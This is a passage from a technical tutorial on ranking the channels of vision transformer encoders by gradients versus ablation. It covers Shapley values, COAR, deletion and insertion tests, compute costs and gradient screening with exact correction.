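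How well gradients match ablation can also depend on the task a model has learned. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares gradient size with the effect of ablation for components of transformers trained on simple sequence tasks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one. For sorting, it was just as low with zero ablation as with mean ablation, and in one of the ten training runs it was −0.18. The study ranks components by gradient size alone, which is closer to saliency than to gradient times activation, so it doesn't show that the Taylor estimate would have failed as badly.

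### What is known for vision encoders

No published study seems to have correlated a gradient ranking with a removal ranking over the individual channels of a vision transformer encoder. DReX comes closest, but it does not report a correlation between its two rankings.

The closest evidence suggests caution about gradient scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses attribution patching in a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP to score connections between learned features, with each feature's median activation as the baseline. It reports that noisy gradients in vision transformers make these estimates considerably worse. Correcting the gradients made the resulting circuits up to 1.6 times as faithful, meaning they reproduced the model's output better. Because the paper scores connections rather than channels, and faithfulness is measured for a whole circuit,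 this figure can't be converted into a rank correlation between gradient and ablation scores.

If no one has measured how well gradient scores agree with ablation for a given encoder, the analyst has to do so. The comparison is fair only if both scores use the same images, site, baseline and output measure, and the same rule for signs and averaging. It should include channels from the bottom of the gradient ranking as well as the top, because saturation and cancellation both produce important channels with gradient scores near zero, and ablating only the top channels would miss them.

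## Testing whether a ranking is right

A gradient ranking can match ablation exactly and still miss channels that matter, because both methods change one channel at a time. Suppose the output is $\min(a+b,\,1)$, and channels $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Setting either channel to zero leaves the output at 1, so both ablation scores are zero. Both gradients are also zero, because $a+b$ is 2 and a small change in one channel can't bring the sum below 1. But setting both channels to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network of this kind to show that ablation and gradients can both miss the same inputs.

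If both channels of a redundant pair score low, pruning deletes them together and destroys the output, even though deleting either one alone would be safe. The ranking also misleads anyone who wants to know what a readout relies on, because neither channel appears near the top.

### Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit between redundant channels. Start with every channel at its baseline, restore the channels one by one in some order, and record how much the output rises when channel $k$ returns. The Shapley value of $k$ is the average rise over all possible orders:

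$$\phi_k = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{k\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ channels, and $v(C)$ is the output when the channels in $C$ have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. In the example, the channels can return in only two orders. In both, the first channel to return raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each channel averages 0.5. Integrated gradients give the same answer if both channels move together from zero.

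*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) applies the Shapley formula to the neurons of one layer with zero as the baseline, and proves that a neuron whose value is already zero always scores zero. Shapley values with this baseline therefore share zero ablation's failure to credit a channel for being inactive. They also take far more computation, because the exact value for one of 768 channels involves $2^{767}$ subsets of the others. In practice, researchers estimate it from random samples.

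The extra work of ablation can produce a better ranking. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) ranks the filters of an image classifier for single classes. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values for "carousel" cut accuracy on that class to 20%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. When the filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient method, using the same number of images, accuracy fell only to 64% and 40%. The test favors Shapley values, though, because they are
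computed by removing filters and the test also removes filters.

A score of 0.5 still doesn't reveal that two channels are redundant. If the output were $0.5a + 0.5b$, each channel would also get 0.5, but deleting one would then cost 0.5 instead of nothing. The interaction between the channels separates the two cases. If $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the drops from removing each channel alone and $d_{ab}$ is the drop from removing both, the interaction is

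$$I_{ab} = d_{ab} - d_a - d_b.$$

The interaction between two channels is the drop in output from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. It is 0 for the weighted sum and +1 for the redundant pair. For the product $h_1h_2$ from the previous section it is −1, because removing either channel destroys the whole output. Measuring every pair among 768 channels takes 294,528 joint removals per image, and this still leaves out interactions among three or more channels.

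### Backups in trained models

Redundancy in trained transformers can hide the main parts of a mechanism. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2 small on the task of working out which of two people received something. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. Removing all three lowers the model's margin for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

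Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, so no score built from those three quantities can distinguish them. They propose measuring each component's ablation effect twice, in the intact model and after removing the main components, and ranking components by how much the effect grows.

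The researchers tested the remedy on the eight known backups, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 by chance). Single ablation scored 0.60, ordinary attribution patching 0.65, AtP\* 0.67 and the two-stage comparison 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage at similar depths, the two-stage score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the original three heads rather than to damage in general.

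In principle, the same procedure works for channels. An analyst removes the top 20 channels, rescores the rest, and looks for channels whose scores have risen sharply. The analyst has to know or guess the main group first, and that group's channels may not be in the top 20 if they are redundant with one another.

For vision transformers, the evidence on redundancy comes from ablating whole layers. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) replaced the contributions of layers with their dataset means, starting from the last layer and working backwards, and measured ImageNet accuracy. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy quickly dropped to zero. In four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been replaced. MaxViT lost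 very little accuracy when its last four layers were replaced.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet-trained models encode useful features redundantly across layers. Training labels don't explain the difference, because DINO learned from ImageNet without them. But the order of removal allows another explanation. Once every layer after some depth is constant, the classifier is in effect using the residual stream at that depth. The gradual decline may therefore show only that these models have class information early, in a form the classifier can use. In the redundant pair, removing either $a$ or $b$ alone causes no loss, but the experiment only removes late layers while keeping early ones, not the reverse.

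A low score for a late channel means less in an ImageNet-trained encoder than in CLIP or DINOv2, because earlier layers may be able to supply what the channel provides. The score won't show whether they do.

### COAR: scoring components by predicting unseen ablations

If single removals miss joint effects, an analyst can remove many components at once and work out each one's share afterwards. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For each image, it works as follows:

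1. Choose a random 5% of the components, set them to zero, and record the output. Shah and colleagues use the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.
2. Repeat this many times with new random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were kept.

If $C'$ is the set of ablated components, the fitted model is

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{j \notin C'} w_j,$$

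and the weight $w_j$ is the score of component $j$.

Their ViT-B/16 has 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix that computes one output number. Each block has 6,912 rows: 2,304 for the queries, keys and values, 768 for the attention output, and 3,072 and 768 for the two MLP matrices. The 3,072 rows correspond to MLP channels, because zeroing one makes its channel the same for every image. Zeroing one of the 768 rows in the attention output matrix or the second MLP matrix stops that matrix from adding image-dependent values to one residual channel, which is less drastic than removing the channel from the stream. The regression uses 200,000 random ablations per image.

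Shah and colleagues test COAR's scores by ablating random component subsets that were not used in the fitting, then correlating the actual outputs with the predicted ones. This procedure is COAR's main contribution to testing, and it can be applied to any method that gives each component a number, because those numbers can be added up in place of the regression weights. The table gives the average correlation over test images when the ablated subsets contain 5% or 10% of the components.

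| Method | How it scores a component | ViT-B/16, 5% | ViT-B/16, 10% | ResNet-50, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | Regression on random ablations | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | Ablating that component alone | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times parameter | First-order estimate of leave-one-out | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Neuron conductance | Integrated gradients along a path of images | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
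| Internal influence | Integrated gradients on each layer's activations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

COAR predicts best in every case, but its lead is much smaller on the vision transformer than on ResNet-50. One likely reason is that the transformer tolerates ablation better. Shah and colleagues found that zeroing 15% of the components lowered accuracy significantly in the ResNets but not in the ViT. The effects of smaller disturbances are usually closer to additive, which helps any method that adds up individual effects. On a smaller ViT trained on CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation was 0.65.

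The table also shows that on the ViT, the gradient estimate predicts almost as well as the ablations it approximates (0.54 against 0.65), while on ResNet-50 it predicts half as well. This is encouraging for gradient scores in vision transformers, although the table compares how well the two methods predict, not how they rank channels.

Conductance and internal influence do so badly partly because neither is meant to estimate the effect of zeroing a row of weights. In *Neuron Shapley*, removing the top 20 filters by conductance cut accuracy on the class to 40%, so those filters did matter for it.

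COAR has an advantage in this test because Shah and colleagues fitted and tested it with the same intervention, zero ablation of a random 5% of components. Leave-one-out scores come from removing a single component, but the test uses them to predict the effect of removing 4,147. When the test ablates 10% of components, COAR's predictions are also extrapolations, and its correlation on the ViT falls from 0.76 to 0.58. That is still 0.19 higher than the leave-one-out correlation, so the match between fitting and test conditions can't explain COAR's whole lead.

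In a small ResNet, Shah and colleagues also halved the activations instead of zeroing them, and the resulting scores still predicted the effects of zeroing. But halving moves a value in the same direction as zeroing, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores would predict the effects of mean or resample ablation.

The fraction of components ablated also affects how much credit redundant components get. In the example of $\min(a+b,1)$, ablating channel $a$ changes the output only when $b$ is missing. If each channel is missing from 5% of the samples independently, the regression gives each a weight of 0.05, which is above the leave-one-out value of zero but far below the Shapley value of 0.5. Ablating half of the components each time would give 0.5, but the outputs of such a damaged encoder might be poor evidence about the intact one.

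An additive score can't represent interactions, whatever the fraction. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) criticizes COAR and similar methods for this and proposes adding terms for joint effects. It applies them to classifying particle jets, where three quantities may vary together in a way that no set of pairs reveals. For all of the ViT's components, pairs alone would add 3.4 billion terms, so a search for interactions has to start from a shortlist.

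Random subsets also rarely contain many of the highest-scoring components, so a high correlation doesn't show what ablating them all would do. An editing experiment on CLIP ViT-B/16 tests this more directly. Adding misleading words to a picture can change CLIP's answer, for example from a household object to "taxi". Shah and colleagues scored the components on 25 images with and without artificial text, then ablated the components that hurt the model most when text was present. Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on images with artificial text and from 54% to 86% on photographs of real written labels, while accuracy on images without added text held steady. The photographs of real labels weren't used to choose the components, so this is good evidence that the scores identified a real weakness.

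### Deletion and insertion curves

Many evaluations use only the order of the scores. A deletion curve shows the output as the analyst removes channels from the top of the ranking downwards. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts with every channel removed and restores them from the top, so a good ranking gives a large area. For $K$ channels, the two areas are

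$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(\text{top } i \text{ removed}), \qquad A_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(\text{only top } i \text{ kept}).$$

Bau and colleagues tested one point on each curve when they removed the top 20 units for "ski resort" and then kept only those 20.

These tests become circular when the removal in the test is the same as the removal that produced the scores. The readout $y = 0.1a + 2b + c$ from the previous section shows how. Take an image with $a = 50$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3.5$, so that $y$ is 10.5. Zero ablation ranks the channels a, c, b, and mean ablation, averaged over images, ranks them b, c, a. The areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better, are:

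| Ranking | Test sets channels to zero | Test sets channels to their means |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b (from zero ablation) | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| b, c, a (from mean ablation) | 4.5 | 8.2 |

Each ranking scores best on the test that uses its own baseline. If a paper scores channels by zeroing them and then reports the best deletion curve under zeroing, it has shown very little about whether its ranking is better than one based on replacing channels with their means. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the same point about language models, noting that a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory set the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that measure the change in predicted probability.

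That bound holds only when effects add up. Suppose the output is $\min(a+b,1) + 0.1c$ and all three channels equal 1. Removing one channel at a time gives $a$ and $b$ scores of zero and $c$ a score of 0.1, so $c$ ranks first. Deleting in the order $c$, $a$, $b$ gives an area of 0.67, whereas $a$, $b$, $c$ gives 0.4. If another ranking does better than a zero-ablation ranking on a zero-deletion test, redundancy is a likely cause, which is useful to know. Using zeroing for both the score and the test is also harmless if someone really will zero the channels, because the test then measures the effect of doing so.

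Researchers testing image maps have found further problems with removal-based tests, most of which also apply to channels. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses networks built so that the important inputs are known in advance. When the network reacts to altered images unlike any it was trained on, the insertion and deletion tests agree much less with the known answer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common tests on ResNets and vision transformers often fail to distinguish real maps from random ones.

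*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shape of the removed region can reveal the image's class. For example, removing exactly the pixels of a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole. Ranking channels separately for each image has a similar weakness, because the pattern of zeroed channels depends on the image. Using a single ranking for the whole dataset avoids this problem, because the same channels are removed every time.

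Retraining the model after each deletion removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) lists this among the standard protocols. But retraining can hide a bad ranking of channels, as it does in pruning.

### High scores from a different computation

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that an explanation can pass an insertion test without reflecting how the model made its prediction. They built image maps to score well on the test. At each of five levels, from 10% to 90% of the image replaced, an optimiser searches for the mask whose kept pixels give the predicted class the highest logit. The map is the average of the five masks.

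On 3,000 ImageNet images, these maps reached an insertion area of 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods, but the maps were scattered fragments. When the researchers started from a black image and optimised the perturbation for a particular class, the networks predicted that class in over 90% of trials. The black image contained no evidence for any class, so the perturbation must have created it.

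Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the high scores depended on the channels behind the original prediction. They zeroed channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels still at zero and calculated how much of the score survived. On VGG-16, the main established methods kept 36% to 42% of their scores, while the optimised maps kept 79%, evidently because they produced the same answer largely through other channels. Zeroing the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score, so the number of missing channels didn't cause the drop.

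Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimiser step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The table compares maps with and without ClipGrad on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and gives the range for five established methods.

| Measure on DeiT-Small | Optimised freely | With ClipGrad | Five established methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.844 | 0.609 | 0.488–0.596 |
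| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.061–0.243 |
| Black images that produce the requested class | 99.5% | 0.1% | – |
| Cosine similarity to the original activations | 0.826 | 0.918 | 0.858–0.871 |
| Share of score left without the supporting tokens | 0.453 | 0.397 | 0.364–0.467 |

The deletion curve would not have exposed the freely optimised maps, since their area is well within the normal range. The last row, which uses patch tokens instead of channels, would not have exposed them either, since two of the established methods had a larger share left than the optimised maps. ClipGrad does better on the similarity figures partly because it directly constrains the activations being compared. The strongest evidence for the transformer is therefore the black-image test.

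These are maps of pixels. Ranking channels by single removals or gradients involves no optimiser that could exploit the test, although learning a ranking by optimising masks over channels does. The underlying problem still applies to any insertion test on channels. If an encoder still outputs "dog" with 95% of its channels set to zero, the remaining 5% are enough to produce that answer under those conditions, but the intact encoder may normally produce it in another way. Deletion comes closer to testing what the intact encoder uses, particularly in the first few steps, when most of the computation is still undisturbed.

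*Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, trains a system on such measures to produce importance maps for ViT-B/16. It also reports evaluations beyond the training objective to check that the gains aren't an artefact of that objective.

### Checks to run

If a ranking is right, removing its top channels should do more damage than removing random ones. The comparison needs many random sets of the same size from the same block, because a single set may be unrepresentative. Matching the random channels to the top ones by typical activation size also helps, since zeroing large values does damage whatever they represent. If removing the top 20 channels does no more damage than removing random sets, either the ranking is poor or the test can't detect a good one. Researchers can find out which by using a readout with known weights on only ten of the encoder's final channels, because a working method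 and test should identify those ten.

The analyst should also compare the damage from removing all the top channels at once to the sum of their individual scores. Joint damage well above the sum suggests redundancy, and it is then worth rescoring the remaining channels with the top group removed.

The test should use a different baseline from the one used to compute the scores. For example, if the ranking was made by zeroing channels, the test could use mean or resample ablation. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) do this for models of tabular data in *BASED-XAI*. They also add columns of random numbers and disregard any feature that ranks below them. An encoder has no spare channels for this, but an analyst can add random inputs to a readout before training it.

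Researchers should rank channels on one set of images and test the ranking on another, and they should fix the number of channels to remove before looking at the test set. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of image maps for a different kind of vision model, is a good example. It chose its settings on calibration images and named mean-colour replacement as the main test in advance. It then ran that test on 1,000 held-out images and repeated it with blurring.

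A ranking should also stay much the same when the images change. The simplest check is to split the images into two halves, rank the channels on each, and compare the rankings. One measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which Hameed and colleagues use to choose a sample size. It is the share of channel pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A low value isn't always a problem, because hundreds of channels with scores near zero will change places at random. The overlap between the two top-20 lists is often more informative. With 768 channels, two random top-20 lists would have about half a channel in common on average.

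Claims about particular channels need a correction for multiple tests, as in DReX, and more so when there are more channels. If none of the 36,864 MLP channels in ViT-B/16 had any effect, about 369 would still pass at a threshold of 0.01. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest common one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000013 for 768 channels. A permutation test needs at least 76,799 random permutations per channel to produce a p-value that small, so no channel can pass with only 1,000. The false discovery rate correction that Skaza and colleagues used is less strict when many channels have real effects.

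Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't reveal a fault in the procedure itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because it lacked this correction. The paper recommends treating claims about a model's workings as statistical claims, and uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that still returns an explanation when the system contains nothing to find. To test for this in a ranking based on accuracy or on correlation with human ratings, the analyst can shuffle the labels among the test images and rerun the whole analysis. Hardly any channel should then pass the corrected significance test.

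## What removal costs and how to reduce it

Removing a channel requires running the network again on every image, as do most checks on the resulting ranking. Doing this for every channel in an encoder can take days, while computing gradients takes seconds. The difference hardly matters for channels close to the output, because only a small part of the network has to run again.

### Counting forward passes

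Let $N$ be the number of images, $K$ the number of channels and $\rho_k$ the share of the network that has to run again after removing channel $k$. Let $M$ be the number of outputs to explain. Measured in forward passes through the whole network, the two costs are

$$C_{\text{removal}} = N\Bigl(1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\Bigr), \qquad C_{\text{gradient}} \approx N(1+2M).$$

Computing gradients for one output takes about as much compute per image as three forward passes. The backward pass counts as two because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the derivative with respect to the layer's input and one for the derivative with respect to its weights. Channel scores don't need the weight derivatives, so switching them off brings the total closer to two forward passes.

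A single removal run gives the change in every class score for one channel, whereas a backward pass gives the gradients of one class score for every channel. Computing gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes about 2,000 passes per image, which is more than removing 768 channels one at a time. Integrated gradients with 20 points along the path take about 20 times as long as a single gradient.

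### A large case and a small one

DeiT-B has 46,848 channels (768 residual, 12 × 768 attention and 12 × 3,072 MLP). Scoring them all by ablation on 2,000 images, as UP-ViTs does, takes 93.7 million forward passes. Yu and Wu report that DeiT-B processes 199.2 images per second on a TITAN Xp graphics card in batches of 32. At that speed, ablation would take about 5.4 days, while computing gradients of one output would take about 30 seconds. Both times are estimates based on the published speed. Yu and Wu list 58.1 images per second for the same model in another experiment, which would increase the 5.4 days to almost 19. At either speed, ablation would take about 15,600 times as long as gradients.

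The 30-second figure is for an output such as the margin between two classes. Yu and Wu score channels by KL divergence. Its first derivative is zero, so a gradient version has to use the second-order estimate with randomly drawn classes. With ten draws per image, this would take about three and a half minutes.

Removal takes relatively little computation for DReX, the model of image complexity, because Skaza and colleagues only have to rerun its small trained part after each removal. Scoring 384 channels on 2,880 images takes 1.1 million of these runs. The trained part has about 1.8 million parameters and processes one vector per image, while the encoder has 21.6 million and processes about 200 tokens per image. By a rough count of multiplications, the 1.1 million runs together take as much work as encoding 460 images. Most of the trained parameters are in the layer that takes in the ResNet-50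 features, and removing a DINOv3 channel doesn't change that layer's output. Storing the output would cut the work of these runs by about four-fifths.

### Savings that leave the scores unchanged

Removing a channel in block 9 can't affect blocks 1 to 8, so an analyst can store the output of block 8 and restart from there. For MLP channels, the analyst can skip block 9 as well. Setting hidden unit $k$ to zero after GELU subtracts exactly $h_k w_k$ from each token's block output, where $w_k$ is the unit's row in the second MLP matrix. The analyst can make this subtraction on the stored output of block 9 and run only the later blocks.

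Removing an MLP channel then takes 46% of a full pass, averaged over the 12 blocks of DeiT-B, and removing an attention channel takes about 51%. The 768 residual channels still need full passes, because Yu and Wu remove them from every block. The total falls from 46,848 passes per image to about 22,400, or from 5.4 days to 2.6. This method requires storing the tokens that enter a block, which take up 0.6 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision, or 1.2 gigabytes for 2,000 images. An analyst who finishes one block before starting the next needs to store only one block's tokens at a time.

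Batching puts many removals into one run. The analyst copies an image's stored activations 32 times, removes a different channel from each copy, and runs all the copies together. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the processor spends less time idle. This helps most when there are few images or when little of the network has to run again. DeiT-B's speed of 199 images per second already reflects batching, so batching wouldn't shorten the 5.4 days much. Spreading the work over eight cards would cut the time to about 16 hours, even without caching, because no removal depends on the result of another.

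### Fewer images

Scoring channels on 200 images instead of 2,000 takes a tenth of the compute and makes the standard error of each average score about 3.2 times as large. The smaller sample may be enough to separate the strongest channels from the rest, but it won't rank hundreds of weak channels reliably.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the scores of rarely active channels. If a channel matters on one image in a thousand, a random sample of 2,000 images has an 86% chance of including at least one of those images, and a sample of 200 has an 18% chance. If the sample includes none, the channel's score and standard error are both zero, so the analyst cannot tell from the results that the channel matters on other images.

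Some channels can be tested on more images than others. Kramár and colleagues describe a scheme that measures every component on one new input, ranks the components by their average effect so far, scores the top few on all inputs, and repeats. Components with large effects get complete scores early if they matter on many of the inputs.

### Removing groups of channels

An analyst who wants the ten most important of 768 channels can first remove all the channels in 96 groups of eight, one group at a time, which takes 96 runs per image. The important channels lie in at most ten of those groups, so testing each channel in those groups individually takes at most 80 more runs, for a total of at most 176. Larger groups need fewer runs in the first stage but more in the second. Kramár and colleagues test this approach with fixed blocks and with blocks inside larger blocks.

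Methods for drawing heat maps from convolutional networks use grouping for the same reason. Ablation-CAM zeroes each feature map in turn and weights the map by the effect. *Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) first clusters similar feature maps. It then splits each cluster repeatedly to form a binary tree, measures the effect of removing each subgroup, and prunes branches from the tree. This takes less than half the time of Ablation-CAM. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) scores whole clusters without splitting them, which takes fewer forward passes than scoring every feature map. Its result depends on the chosen number of clusters, and it can't rank channels because it doesn't score single feature maps.

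A group's score is informative only if the effects of its channels don't largely cancel. If one channel raises the output by 2 and another in the same group lowers it by 2, the group scores zero, and a search that skips low-scoring groups misses both. Clustering by similar activations doesn't prevent this, because later layers can give two similar channels opposite weights.

Clustering helps with redundancy. Two channels that carry the same information are likely to fall into one group, and removing the group shows their joint effect even if each channel alone scores zero. The search should then report the two channels as a pair, since the effect disappears when they are tested separately.

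Removing a random subset of channels in each run is another way to score many channels per run. Kramár and colleagues include each component in a subset with a fixed probability and draw a new input for every run. A component's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. With 768 channels, a probability of 5% and 20,000 runs, each channel is removed in about 1,000 runs. One-at-a-time removal would need 768,000 runs to test each channel on 1,000 images. But whenever a channel is removed, about 38 others are removed with it, and their effects add noise that can hide the effect of a weak channel.

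Random subsets require fewer runs when each run uses a new image, so they suit averages over a dataset. For a single image, they can require more runs than ordinary removal. COAR, for example, uses more than twice as many runs per image as there are components to score.

### Screening with gradients

Kramár and colleagues combined gradients with removal, and in their tests on language models this found the most important components in the fewest runs. They computed gradient estimates for all components, sorted them by absolute size, and measured the exact effects from the top down. For DeiT-B, the gradients would take less than a minute, and an exact check of the top 500 channels on 2,000 images would take about 84 minutes without caching.

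*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies gradient screening to a convolutional CLIP image encoder with 3,072 channels in its last layer. The method keeps the 300 channels with the largest average gradients, masks the image with each channel's activation map, and weights that channel by the model's score for the masked image. It then combines the weighted maps into a heat map and uses this to draw a box around the named object. The table gives the share of correct boxes on COCO, whose photographs often show several objects, and accuracy averaged over three overlap thresholds on ImageNet-v2, where most images show one main object.

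| Channels used | COCO | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 20.4% | 57.8% |
| 300 with the largest gradients | 20.8% | 56.6% |
| 300 at random | 18.6% | 55.1% |

Screening cut the time per image to less than a seventh with little change in accuracy. But random channels did almost as well on ImageNet-v2, so the experiment gives only modest evidence that gradients identify the right channels. The experiment also masks the image instead of zeroing the channel, and it evaluates the heat map, not whether the shortlist contains the most important channels. On CLIP's ViT-B/32, the screening method did about as well as an existing transformer method, and Chen and colleagues say the screening method doesn't generalise well to transformers.

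### What screening misses

An exact check of the shortlisted channels identifies those whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any channel with a small estimate and a large effect, because that channel never reaches the shortlist. Saturation can make the estimate exactly zero even for a channel whose removal would eliminate the output. That channel would then be at the bottom of the ranking, so doubling the length of the shortlist would not help.

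The simplest safeguard is to remove a random sample of the channels that failed the screen. If 60 such channels all have small effects, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unchecked channels have large ones. Out of 46,000 channels, that could still be more than 2,000, so a clean sample shows only that misses are uncommon.

Kramár and colleagues propose a test for components that a gradient ranking misses. They set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they then test statistically whether the results are compatible with an effect of at least some size $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ they can rule out for all of these components is an upper bound on the largest missed effect. In one of their examples, they located the largest missed component fairly early. In another, which had no large missed component, the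 bound kept falling as they added runs. The bound assumes that effects roughly add, so the test can still miss two redundant channels unless many subsets happen to contain both.

### Correcting the estimates

Exact checks can also improve the estimates of channels that nobody checks. In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, introduced a method for this called GUIDED-AP. They tested it only on language models. For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows:

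1. Compute gradient estimates for all neurons and sort them by absolute size.
2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal parts and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Measure the exact effects of these 64 neurons and take the median of the errors, where an error is the exact effect minus the estimate.
4. Measure the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effects for the 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to the estimates of all the others.

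The correction works because the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which have between 14,336 and 25,600 neurons per layer. They compared it with using the same amount of time to check the largest estimates exactly. Across three tasks, the correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma and by 11% to 24% on the Qwen models. When they recomputed the last step at higher numerical precision, the reduction on Gemma was 10% to 23%.

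The next table gives results for Gemma on a smaller set of prompts. The error is the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of absolute effects. Times are per layer for one prompt. "Names" is the task of working out which of two people received something.

| Method | Names | Recalling facts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | 1.47%, 0.29 s | 1.83%, 0.28 s | 1.40%, 0.29 s |
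| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

Measuring every neuron exactly took 190 to 430 times as long as computing gradients, less than the factor of almost 4,800 expected from the number of forward passes. This is probably because one short prompt leaves most of the processor idle, while exact measurements can run in large batches.

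The correction improves a ranking less than the drop in error suggests, because adding the same number to all unmeasured estimates leaves their signed order unchanged. It can change their order by absolute size, but exact effects have already replaced the largest estimates. Both GUIDED-AP and plain checking found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction is more useful when the sizes of the effects matter, for instance when adding up a whole layer's contribution.

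The random draw in step 2 is essential. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 largest estimates instead, the shift raised the overall error in eight of nine settings, because the errors of large estimates aren't typical of the rest.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component, so it can change their ranking. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on one set of prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added these averages to the mean estimates on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the mean effects by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models. On the names task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. They found no clear improvement in identifying the ten largest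 mean effects.

These results don't show that gradient errors in an image encoder share a sign. The 64 random measurements would show whether they do for a given image. If the errors are about equally often positive and negative, their median will be near zero and the correction will have little effect, but the measurements can still be used to check the gradients.

### Choosing a method

The analyst should first time a few hundred removals at the chosen site and use the result to estimate the time for all channels. If that time is acceptable, testing every channel by removal is the better choice, because it leaves no approximation error to investigate. The times in the table are estimates for an encoder the size of DeiT-B at 199 images per second.

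| Site and number of channels | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Final features with a small readout, up to a few thousand channels | Any | Remove every channel on all images, using stored features |
| One block, 768 to 3,072 channels | Explaining a readout or finding a fault | Remove every channel on a few hundred images, using stored activations (about an hour for the MLP channels of block 6 on 500 images) |
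| All blocks, tens of thousands of channels | Finding the most important channels | Screen with gradients, then remove the top few hundred and a random sample of the rest |
| All blocks, tens of thousands of channels | Compression | Rank with gradients, then remove the lowest-scoring channels of each block together |
| Every channel at every token, over 150,000 values per depth | Locating where a channel matters | Use gradients, with exact removal for a few channels of interest |

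Compression needs a separate check of the lowest-scoring channels, because a pruning tool deletes those first. They can include saturated channels with a false score of zero, which exact checks of the top channels would miss. Removing a block's lowest-scoring channels all at once takes one run per image and also exposes redundant channels, which are harmless to remove singly but can matter when removed together. If the output changes too much, the analyst can split the group in half, test each half, and continue with whichever half does the damage.

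## Ranking directions and learned sparse features instead of single channels

Ablation and gradient scores can both be accurate and still describe an encoder badly, because single channels may be the wrong units to score. An encoder can store information along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many channels. Each channel then carries only a small part of that information, and the ranking depends on how the direction is oriented relative to the channel axes.

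### How rotation changes a ranking

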